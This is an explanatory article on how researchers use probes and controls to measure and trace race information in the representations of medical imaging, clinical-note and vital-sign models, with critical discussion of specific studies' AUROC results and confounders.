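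L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes. Giving a Black patient a 0.9 probability of being Black adds 0.11 to the loss, while giving the same patient 0.1 adds 2.30. The second part, called regularisation, keeps the weights small. Without it, a linear probe on 1,024 numbers can fit almost any labelling of up to 1,025 training patients perfectly, even a random one. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on the validation patients.

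The last step is to compute the AUROC for each racial group on the test patients, with a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws patients from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The bootstrap should again sample patients rather than scans, because repeated scans of one person add little new information.

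The confidence interval matters most for small groups. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on 35 Black patients and 465 others, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. With ten times as many patients, the interval narrows to about 0.72 to 0.78.

For example, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert and averaged each patient's embeddings into one. They split the patients into five parts and scored each part with a linear probe trained on the other four. The AUROC for race, averaged over the groups, was 0.68 for BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and captions), 0.76 for DINOv2 (trained on general images) and 0.78 for RAD-DINO (trained on X-rays).

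### When 90% accuracy means nothing

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test patients are White and 100 are Black. A classifier that ignores the representation and always predicts "White" is right for 90% of patients, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every patient gets the same score.

Suppose a probe correctly identifies 80 of the 100 Black patients and 765 of the 900 White patients. Its accuracy is 84.5%, lower than the 90% achieved by labeling every patient White. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates in the two groups, is 82.5% for the probe and only 50% for the constant answer.

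A probe trained on such uneven groups will rarely predict the smaller one. To correct for this, researchers can sample equal numbers from each group or give patients in small groups more weight in the loss. With a logistic regression, either change mostly shifts the constant b. This moves every patient's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC should hardly change.

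Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, found that balancing the groups in training had only a small effect on a more complicated classifier. They used 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. A frozen foundation model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers, and a second network learned which tiles to weight most when predicting race. Balancing the groups lowered the average AUROC for race over 25 organs from 0.662 to 0.644. The AUROC fell in every organ, but never by more than 0.034.

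With more than two groups, the probe has a set of weights and a constant for each group k:

p(k | z) = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

An AUROC needs two classes, so researchers compute one for each racial group against everyone else and often report only the average. The average can hide large differences between groups. For example, AUROCs of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55 average 0.70, which doesn't describe any of the groups well.

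Merging racial groups can make a linear probe miss race information. Suppose White patients sit near 0 along some direction in the representation, Black patients near −2 and Asian patients near +2, with equally many Black and Asian patients. A linear probe for White against non-White patients would have an AUC of about 0.5 along this direction, because the non-White patients lie on both sides. Separate probes for Black and Asian patients would identify each group easily.

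### Linear or nonlinear, and which layer

A linear probe on the next-to-last layer has the same form as the prediction head, a weighted sum followed by σ. The probe's score therefore measures how much race information the head could use directly.

A nearest-neighbour probe has the same weakness as a t-SNE plot, which is why it performed close to chance in Sourget and colleagues' study of CLIP-based models.

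A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the representation and the answer, so it can respond to combinations of numbers. Suppose two numbers in the representation tend to have the same sign for Black patients and opposite signs for everyone else. If neither number predicts race by itself, and no weighted sum of the two does, a linear probe scores 0.5. A multilayer probe can learn the rule. But with 1,024 inputs and 512 hidden units, it has about 525,000 adjustable values, compared with 1,025 for the linear probe, and can use them to memorise its training patients.

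Whether the extra flexibility helps depends on the model, but running both probes takes little compute. The flexibility made a large difference for several of the CLIP-based models, but in a separate set of probes Askari and Golnari got almost identical race AUROCs for RAD-DINO, 0.802 with a linear probe and 0.804 with a multilayer one. For BiomedCLIP the linear probe did slightly better, at 0.704 against 0.683. A multilayer probe can imitate a linear one, so when it scores lower, the cause is probably its training rather than the representation.

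The probe should use the output of the layer that feeds the prediction or the downstream system, usually the next-to-last. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a later layer can't contain information about race that the earlier one lacked. It can rearrange that information so that a probe detects it more easily, which is why race AUROC can rise from one layer to the next.

### Controls

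The simplest control is to shuffle the race labels and train the probe again. The AUROC should then be about 0.5, and a clearly higher value points to a mistake in the procedure. A single shuffle can give a misleading result by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the results.

Shuffling the labels by patient, so that all of a patient's scans share one random label, can reveal whether the same patients are in both the training and test sets. If they are, the probe can recognise them and score well above 0.5. Shuffling scan by scan would hide this error in the split, because a patient's scans could then have different labels.

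An untrained network has the same layers as the trained one but random weights. Random layers keep some of the information in an image, so a probe may still predict race from their output. If the probe scores much lower on the untrained network than on the trained one, training made race easier to read. If it scores as well on both, there is no sign that training had this effect.

Researchers can test whether a probe needs medically trained features to detect race by probing a network trained on unrelated images. DINOv2 learned from general images, yet its race AUROC on CheXpert was only 0.02 below that of RAD-DINO, whose training data included CheXpert. So general visual features seem to capture most of the race information that a linear probe can find in these X-rays. Glocker and colleagues probed both untrained networks and networks trained on everyday photographs.

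The raw inputs, such as the pixels of a shrunken image or the word counts of a note, are also worth probing. A representation can't contain more about race than its input does. If a simple classifier scores as well on word counts as the probe does on the representation, the model hasn't made race any easier to find.

A probe can also be compared with radiologists. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used 480 MIMIC X-rays, with equal numbers from each subgroup of sex, age and race, to compare a logistic regression on a frozen model with three radiologists who guessed the same attributes from the images. It concluded that the model encoded these attributes beyond human levels. The radiologists had no practice at the task, so their results reflect ordinary experience, and people might do better with training.

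All of these precautions guard against overstating a positive result. To trust a negative one, researchers need a positive control, an attribute that is certainly in the data. Sex is a good choice for chest X-rays. Askari and Golnari got AUROCs for predicting sex of 0.89 with BiomedCLIP, 0.98 with DINOv2 and 1.00 with RAD-DINO. If a probe can't detect sex in a chest X-ray model's representations, its failure to detect race is only weak evidence that they contain no race information.

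### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they created a task in which every distinct word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags had no pattern to discover, a probe could succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

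Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large one can also learn 92.8% of an arbitrary list, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights and using less training data could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to restrain a probe.

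Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word being probed.

When selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so the attribute may still be present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure. Its probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that representations do contain the word's identity, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

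Another option is to measure how hard the labels are for the probe to learn. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes an experiment by Voita and Titov in which a probe was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on the control labels. They calculated that sending the labels to someone who already has the representations would take 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 kilobits for the control labels.

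Hewitt and Liang's control task needs adapting for patients because it relies on the same words appearing in both the training and test sets. With a proper split, no patient is in both sets, so a probe can't predict random labels assigned to individual patients better than chance, and selectivity is just the score on race minus chance. The random labels have to be assigned to something that appears in both sets, such as the scanner. If the probe learns a random label for each scanner, it can distinguish the scanners, and some of its score on race may come from that.

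*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits hospitals even better. Its probes predicted, from the internal states of language models, whether using a given state would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on real labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The probes trained on unshuffled labels beat them by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

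We would shuffle race labels among patients of the same hospital. In the earlier example with equal numbers of patients from Stanford and Emory, a probe that uses only the hospital would reach an AUROC of 0.77 for Black patients with either the real or the shuffled labels. If the probe trained on the real labels scores 0.80, it detects very little about race beyond what the hospital predicts.

### Race in the vectors of a clinical summariser

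Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, used probes to study whether someone with only the vectors computed from a hospital's notes could infer a patient's race. This is a privacy concern because a hospital might restrict access to the notes but store the vectors under looser rules, for search or monitoring.

Liu and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a discharge note from MIMIC with the summary of the hospital stay removed, and had it write the missing summary. The prompt did not include the race field from the patient's record. They probed two vectors. The last-token vector is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to write. The mean-pooled vector is the average of its internal states over the whole prompt.

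Of the 239,467 notes, 71.65% were from White patients, so a probe could have been about 72% accurate by always predicting "White". Liu and colleagues avoided this by balancing the data across five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other). After splitting the notes by patient, they drew 4,000 per group for training and 500 per group for testing, which makes chance accuracy 20%. They used a regularised logistic regression and a nonlinear probe with 128 hidden units.

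With ordinary prompts, both probes were about 23% accurate on the last-token vector. Telling the model to stay neutral about demographics made little difference. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to write good summaries while making race hard for a small classifier to read from the last-token vector. Afterwards, the linear probe was 20.3% accurate (95% interval 18.8% to 21.9%) and the nonlinear one 20.6% (19.1% to 22.2%). Both results are consistent with guessing.

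This is less of a success than it sounds, because the last-token vector had little race information to remove. The mean-pooled vector contained far more, and the linear probe still scored about 32% on it after the fine-tuning. When they aimed the fine-tuning at the mean-pooled vector, the lowest accuracy they reached on the validation notes was 30.8%. The effect on the last-token vector also didn't last. After 800 more steps of the same training, the nonlinear probe was back at 22.8%.

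A test with recorded gender suggests why the last-token score was so low. Notes reveal a patient's sex through pronouns, among other things, and a linear probe on the mean-pooled vector was 99.7% accurate, against 50% for chance. On the last-token vector, before any fine-tuning against gender, it was only 76.9% accurate. The last-token vector seems to keep less information about the patient in general, so its near-chance score for race is weak evidence about what the model has extracted from the note.

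The fine-tuned model's summaries still contained information about race, even though its last-token vector appeared to contain none. A text classifier correctly guessed race from the summaries 29.9% of the time. A language model has access to its states over the whole prompt when it writes, so information missing from the last state can still reach the summary. Fewer than 1% of these summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so the classifier probably relied on medical and social details.

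Human-written summaries also contained such clues. The same type of classifier scored 29.8% on them, and one based on counts of words and word pairs scored 32.8%, about as high as the linear probe on the mean-pooled vector. The comparison is rough because the human summaries weren't the model's input, but it gives no evidence that the model picked up a signal beyond what ordinary clinical prose contains.

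The study covers notes from one hospital, cut to the last 1,024 tokens of the prompt (a token is a word or part of one). The nonlinear probe doesn't look well tuned, since it scored as low as 27.0% on some versions of the mean-pooled vector, where the linear probe never fell below 31.6%. A better probe might find more race information. The scores are accuracies over five equal groups, so they can't be compared directly with the AUROCs from X-ray studies. Liu and colleagues add that a successful probe does not show that the model uses race when it writes.

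### ShortKit-ML: 13 detectors at once

An automated audit runs many tests on a representation and counts how many flag it. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) released *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for such audits, and ran 13 of its detectors on chest X-ray embeddings. These included a probe, a clustering method, statistical comparisons of the groups and fairness measures such as demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction.

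They also made synthetic embeddings with no difference between the groups. Three detectors raised a flag in every one of these null datasets: demographic parity, a search for a "bias direction" using PCA, and a method called SIS that looks for small subsets of the input that suffice for a prediction. A flag from any of the three is worthless, so Cajas and colleagues recommend counts that leave them out. For race, this cuts the agreement roughly in half:

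| Dataset | Models tested | Detectors that flagged race | Without the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 7 | 6–7 of 13 | 3–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 4 | 5 of 13 | 2–3 of 10 |

Even the adjusted counts are probably too high. A fourth detector, based on frequencies, also flagged every null dataset once the embeddings had 512 dimensions, and RAD-DINO's have 768. Without that detector, the CheXpert counts drop to 2–3 of 9. In MIMIC-CXR, only the clustering method still flags race for three of the four models.

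The null datasets may be a poor guide because real embeddings evidently behave differently from synthetic ones. A detector based on geometry flagged every null dataset whose embeddings had 256 or more numbers, but it never flagged any of the real chest X-ray embeddings in the main tests. It would be better to keep the real embeddings, shuffle the race labels among patients and count the flags that remain.

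The detectors also barely distinguish between attributes. Cajas and colleagues note that the flags for age and race were identical within every model, which they put down to the fixed thresholds. In their main results, the probe was the only one of the 13 detectors whose flag ever differed between sex, age and race for the same model. The other 12 may be responding to some general property of the embeddings, so their agreement on race is weak evidence about race.

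The probe did not detect race in any of the 11 tests, though it detected sex in most. Cajas and colleagues conclude that race is encoded in a more distributed or nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Askari and Golnari's results. On the same collection, their linear probes predicted race with AUROCs of 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.78 for RAD-DINO, two of the models Cajas and colleagues tested.

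The cut-off is a likelier explanation. Cajas and colleagues mention 70% accuracy as a sign of high risk. If the probe's scores follow normal curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78 correspond to accuracies of about 69% and 71%. A probe could therefore detect a good deal of race information and still fall below the cut-off, especially with 2,000 samples instead of 15,000 patients. Cajas and colleagues also merged all non-White patients in MIMIC-CXR into one group, which makes a miss even more likely. An automated audit should report each detector's score with its confidence interval and the scores it gets with shuffled labels, because a tick or a blank can depend on whether the probe scores above or below 70%.

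## Finding where the race information comes from

A probe score of 0.80 doesn't show what the probe has detected. The signal could come from a sensor that misreads dark skin, from illnesses that are more common in one group, from the words staff choose, or from the body itself. These sources call for different responses. A hospital can replace a bad sensor, and training on data from more hospitals may weaken a signal that comes from one hospital's equipment. A signal that comes from illness is harder to address, because removing information about kidney disease to hide race would make the model's predictions worse.

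### How to trace a signal

The quickest check is to predict race from the suspected source alone, without the representation. For a yes-or-no factor this takes only arithmetic. If a fraction p of Black patients and a fraction q of White patients have the factor, knowing it separates the groups with

AUROC = 0.5 + |p − q| / 2

In the MIMIC X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, 16% of scans from Black patients and 27% from White patients were labeled with pleural effusion. A perfect effusion detector used to predict race would score only 0.555, so a probe that scores 0.80 must be detecting much more than the effusion label.

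Researchers can also hold the factor constant. They match each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex and diagnosis, or compute the AUROC only among patients from the same hospital. In the earlier example with equal numbers of patients from Stanford and Emory, a probe that detects only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.77 overall but 0.5 within each hospital. Matching is limited by the detail in the records, since one patient can be much sicker than another with the same diagnosis.

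One method is to alter the input, by blanking out part of an image or deleting words from a note, and train the probe again. If the score falls, the removed part carried race information that the rest doesn't duplicate. An unchanged score doesn't rule out race information in the removed part, because the rest may contain the same information.

Finally, researchers can test the probe on data from another hospital. If it no longer predicts race there, the signal probably came from the first hospital's equipment, practices or patients. The signal isn't necessarily anatomical even if the probe still works, because hospitals across a country buy similar devices and follow similar practices.

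### Vital signs and the pulse oximeter

In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (2024), Liao, Voldman and colleagues studied how much race information remains in networks trained for a clinical task. They used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV to train networks on measurements taken over time, without race as an input. Each network predicted either death in hospital or the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. They then froze the networks and trained new models to predict race from the hidden layers. Across nine networks, the AUROC for race was 0.767 to 0.810, compared with 0.833 from the original measurements, so training for the clinical task removed little of the race information.

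The models also worked on eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals, without retraining. The AUROC for race there was 0.709 to 0.767, so the signal probably doesn't come mainly from one Boston hospital's practices. Part of it could come from illness, because the same hidden layers could also be used to predict kidney disease (0.889 to 0.916) and diabetes (0.765 to 0.814).

Liao and colleagues also gave one network 18 patient characteristics directly, including race, sex, age and 15 illnesses. Its error in predicting the SOFA score was 1.69 to 1.70 with them and 1.69 without, which they take as further evidence that the measurements already encode these characteristics. But the error would also stay the same if the characteristics didn't help predict organ failure.

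STEER, the proposed remedy, splits the representation into one part that holds the sensitive attribute and another for the clinical task. In the version that separated race best, the sensitive part predicted race with an AUROC of 0.755, and the clinical part predicted the SOFA score with an error of 1.76. Neither figure measures how much race information remains in the clinical part. That would require a separate probe trained to predict race from the clinical part.

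In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) narrowed the search to four vital signs from eICU (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation). They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness. Their tuned XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC was also 0.74 for Hispanic and Black patients, and 0.67 for Hispanic and White patients, though these groups were much smaller. Matching Black and White patients on exact age, rather than within five years, gave an AUROC of 0.78, so the remaining age differences don't explain the result.

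The patients had two kinds of reading for both oxygen and blood pressure, so the devices could be compared directly. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. Earlier research had found that skin colour affects its readings. An arterial line takes measurements from inside an artery.

| Input used to predict Black or White | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Heart and breathing rates, oxygen by pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
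| Heart and breathing rates, oxygen by arterial line | 0.60 |
| Heart and breathing rates, blood pressure by arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Heart and breathing rates, blood pressure by arterial line | 0.63 |
| How often staff took measurements | 0.57 |
| Invasive measurements only | 0.64 |

The pulse oximeter is clearly a source of race information, and the arm cuff seems to add none. The abstract reports that the 0.74 holds "even when controlling for known factors", but that figure comes from a model that used pulse-oximeter readings, and it falls to 0.64 without them.

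Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect a severity score that works differently across groups, or how doctors choose who gets an arterial line. The hospital may also contribute, because it isn't a matching variable and hospitals differ in both equipment and racial makeup. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because the estimates seem unstable. Logistic regression scored 0.73 from the heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter, but only 0.61 from the full set of vital signs.

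### What nurses write

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether models could predict race from nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC and 29,807 from Columbia University's hospital in New York, all of them Black or White. They deleted words that name race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and at Columbia they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could reveal it. Their best models still predicted race from word counts with an AUROC of 0.83 in MIMIC and 0.78 at Columbia. The AUROC stayed above 0.7 among patients with the same illness, such as diabetes or high blood pressure, and within each hospital unit.

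Some of the most predictive words concern illness, such as "sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension), which pointed to Black patients. Others concern religion and background, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "kosher" and "Russian" for White patients. Skin descriptions such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were especially informative and pointed to White patients, although nurses should be noting these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that staff may be missing them on darker skin, but the notes alone aren't enough to confirm this.

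Nurses also described Black and White patients and their families differently. Among married women in MIMIC, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. The word "difficult" appeared in notes on 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, though sometimes in phrases like "difficult stick", meaning a patient whose veins are hard to find. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. These differences raise concerns about care, but they can't explain much of the race signal. By the formula above, "difficult" gives an AUROC of 0.515 and "demanding" 0.504.

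Adam and colleagues trained a language model, SciBERT, to predict race from single notes, and it did respond to such wording. When they added a sentence calling a mother "loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient, the model's prediction changed from Black to White. They saw this in several notes but don't report how often it happened.

Deleting common skin-related words lowered the AUROC in MIMIC from 0.83 to 0.76, and deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73. So a hospital couldn't hide race by adding a few more words to its redaction list.

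Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten of the redacted MIMIC notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that models can detect race where human experts can't, but the choice of notes weakens this comparison. The model had classified four of them correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about the other two, so it would have scored about 50% on the same test. The result does show that the physicians had little idea of the patients' race, so they would struggle to notice if a model's advice depended on it.

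The last experiment tested whether this hidden information could affect what a model recommends. Adam and colleagues took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned an invented condition to half of the patients. They also simulated biased treatment decisions. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition got the treatment, but only 70% of Black patients with it did. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the condition and the redacted notes. The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients than for White patients, by about 3 percentage points when the gap in the training decisions was 10 points and by nearly 10 when it was 30.

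Because the simulation assigned the condition at random, the notes could help predict treatment only through race. The simulation is therefore good evidence that redacted notes can pass on about a third of a bias in past decisions, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. Real notes would also contain medical reasons for treatment, and a model might rely mostly on those.

### Age, sex and illness in medical images

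Confounders can inflate a model's score for predicting race even when an image contains almost no other race information. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) showed this with ultrasound videos of the heart in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. Networks trained at Stanford predicted race with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

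Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of training patients while keeping the number the same. In a balanced set, men made up half of the White patients and half of the non-White patients. In the most skewed set, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient a woman, so a network could "predict race" just by detecting sex. They did the same with age, divided at 65. Depending on the skew, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The higher scores make sense only if the test patients had a similar skew, since sex doesn't help to predict race in a balanced test set. When they predicted sex or age instead and skewed the mix by race, the scores hardly changed.

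This shows what an extreme confounder can do, but real confounders are much weaker. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men, so sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.52. Chronic kidney disease, which was present for 41% of scans from Black patients and 25% from White patients, gives 0.58. A logistic regression that also used the patients' other illnesses reached 0.62 for distinguishing White from non-White patients. At Cedars-Sinai, the networks scored 0.63 from the best single view of the heart, 0.55 to 0.59 from the other three, and 0.71 from all four combined. Illness could therefore account for most of what a single view reveals about race, if the networks can detect these illnesses in the videos.

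Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, trained a network on CheXpert chest X-rays to tell White from non-White patients, then tested it on MIMIC X-rays with different mixes of sex and age. As they changed the mix from one extreme to the other, the AUROC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 for sex and 0.85 for age. These results are evidence against their conclusion that confounders may be the main basis for predicting race. At the 100% setting, all the White patients were women and all the non-White patients were men, and the network still reached 0.87. If it had been detecting mainly sex, reversing the link between sex and race should have pushed its AUROC far below 0.5 at one of the extremes.

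### X-ray settings

The way staff take an X-ray can also reveal race. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters from behind, while very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed, from the front. If one racial group gets more bedside X-rays, the view predicts both race and illness. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), Lotter's 2024 study of acquisition settings found that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to race recognition.

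Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how much race information remains in an X-ray without its spatial structure. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. The best reported AUROC from these counts was 0.77, for distinguishing Black patients from all others. This figure may be a misprint, because the accuracy listed beside it, 68.5%, is lower than the roughly 75% that a model would get by never answering "Black", and swapping the two numbers would fit the other results better. Without restricting the X-ray settings, the best AUROC from a single hospital system was 0.74, in Minnesota.

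They then restricted the X-rays to a single scanner model and held the tube voltage and exposure nearly constant. With full images, the AUROC for Black against White patients was 0.99 both before and after these restrictions, so differences in these settings aren't necessary for recognising race. The scanner was a mobile unit for bedside use, so the view probably varied little either. With grey-level counts alone, the AUROC was only 0.65 before the restrictions and 0.62 after. Even these scores may partly reflect body build, which affects how bright an image is.

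The networks in that experiment were trained to identify race, but Sutariya and Petersen probed a network trained to detect disease. They used one frontal X-ray per patient, and the AUROC for race was 0.639 on MIMIC and 0.623 on CheXpert. They repeated the test after blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, and after cropping each image to a box around the lungs. Neither change affected the AUROC much on MIMIC, but on CheXpert it fell to 0.566 with masking and 0.593 with cropping.

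Masking also lowered the AUROC for disease on CheXpert from 0.742 to 0.696, so some of the lost race information may reflect a worse representation. Cropping gives clearer evidence because it left the disease AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.738. The cropping result suggests that the outer parts of the image supply a small part of the race signal that carries over between hospitals.

*Drop the shortcuts* randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the images during training. This made race harder to detect and reduced racial disparities in error rate by 5.45%. The distortions change body proportions, so the race information may lie partly in shape, but they also make images harder to read in general.

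*RadDiff* (2026), a method that describes in words the differences between two sets of X-rays, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. Its descriptions can suggest causes to test, but they can't show how much each cause contributes to a race score. Scanner settings, for example, can't easily explain the 0.99 that Burns and colleagues got with a single scanner model.

*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (2025) examined the representations from two foundation models, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP, on MIMIC and CheXpert. Simple models could predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type from them. These results overlap. For instance, most Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65, so a representation that encodes age also reveals something about insurance. The study then altered or removed the features most associated with these attributes,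 which hardly affected performance on medical tasks. It concludes that removing features is too simple a remedy because the information is deeply encoded. But stable task performance doesn't show how deeply the information is encoded. The relevant test is whether a new probe can still predict the attributes from the altered representations.

### Anatomy in brain and chest scans

Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to separate anatomy from scanner effects directly. They used a pretrained model to split each brain scan into an image that keeps the structure and a list of 512 numbers that describes the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They then trained networks to tell Black from White participants using the original scan, the anatomy or the contrast. Here are the balanced accuracies, where chance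 is 0.5:

| Dataset | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All three together | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

When trained on one dataset and tested on another, models using anatomy still scored 0.82 to 0.99. Models using contrast scored between 0.50 and 0.60 in five of the six tests and 0.70 in the other. So anatomy seems to carry most of the race signal, while much of the signal in contrast seems specific to a dataset.

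The separation is incomplete, because a probe could still identify the scanner and protocol from the anatomy images 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. Good performance on other datasets makes scanner effects an unlikely explanation for the main result, though ADNI had only 84 Black participants. "Anatomy" also includes the effects of ageing, illness and living conditions on the brain, so the experiment doesn't show that the differences are innate.

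In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) probed a foundation model that turns each chest CT scan into 1,408 numbers. On 2,199 people from a lung-cancer screening trial, logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.878 for race (0.849 for White, 0.856 for Black and 0.929 for Asian participants). But it correctly labelled only 17.6% of scans from Black participants and 24.8% from Asian participants, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the embeddings did not accurately predict race.

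The low accuracy comes largely from the cut-off, because about 94% of the scans were from White participants. The AUROCs show that the embeddings contain race information. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it is weaker than information about sex (0.998) because race has no direct biological representation on a scan, but they didn't test where the race information comes from.

An earlier result suggests that part of the race signal in CT scans is specific to where the scans came from. In *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of Gichoya and colleagues' study, a network trained on scans from the same screening trial reached an AUROC of 0.96 on other participants in the trial but 0.87 on patients at Emory.

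### Tissue slides and diagnosis

The Mount Sinai study includes the largest test of whether diagnosis explains the signal. Chen and colleagues found that race was easiest to predict from skin (AUROC 0.793), stomach (0.776) and bowel (0.759), and almost impossible to predict from the pancreas (0.526). Staining and scanning were centralised, so laboratory differences are a less likely source of the signal than in the pathology data that grouped by medical centre.

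To control for diagnosis, they used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each pathology report and grouped similar diagnoses within each organ. Breast tissue, for example, had ten groups, including fibroadenoma (a benign lump) and invasive cancer. They then measured how well the original predictions separated races within each group. The average AUROC over all organs fell by only 0.012, and for breast it fell from 0.750 to 0.743.

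Chen and colleagues also trained new models on sets of cases with similar diagnoses but different races. The average AUROC fell from the original 0.662 to 0.594, but only 0.013 of that drop is due to diagnosis, because the same training procedure without the diagnosis restriction gave 0.607. The AUROC for skin was still 0.728.

Broad differences in diagnosis therefore explain little of the signal, but the diagnosis groups are too coarse to rule out differences in subtype, severity or treatment history. In skin, pigment in the outer layer is an obvious possible source, and the group's earlier work on skin slides also pointed to that layer. Doctors may also biopsy different parts of the body, or different kinds of rash, depending on the patient's race. Chen and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and haven't tested them on the slides.

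### How much is still unexplained

It's tempting to subtract AUROCs and say that a fall from 0.74 to 0.64 removes 0.10 out of 0.24, or about 40% of the signal. But AUROCs don't add up in this way. If scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a better measure is the squared distance between the curves:

D = 2 [Φ⁻¹(AUROC)]²

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When two sources of race information are independent within each group, their D values add up to the D for both together. On this scale, the main controlled tests left the following:

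| Data | Removed or held constant | AUROC before | AUROC after | Share of D left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Pulse-oximeter and arm-cuff readings | 0.74 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Nursing notes (MIMIC) | 25 most predictive words for each race | 0.83 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Tissue slides | Diagnosis group | 0.66 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | Tube voltage and exposure, on one scanner model | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 100% |

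These shares are rough, because the sources overlap and the slide figures are averages over 25 organs. Deleting words from a note doesn't explain why those words predicted race, since they refer to a mix of illness, skin, religion and family life.

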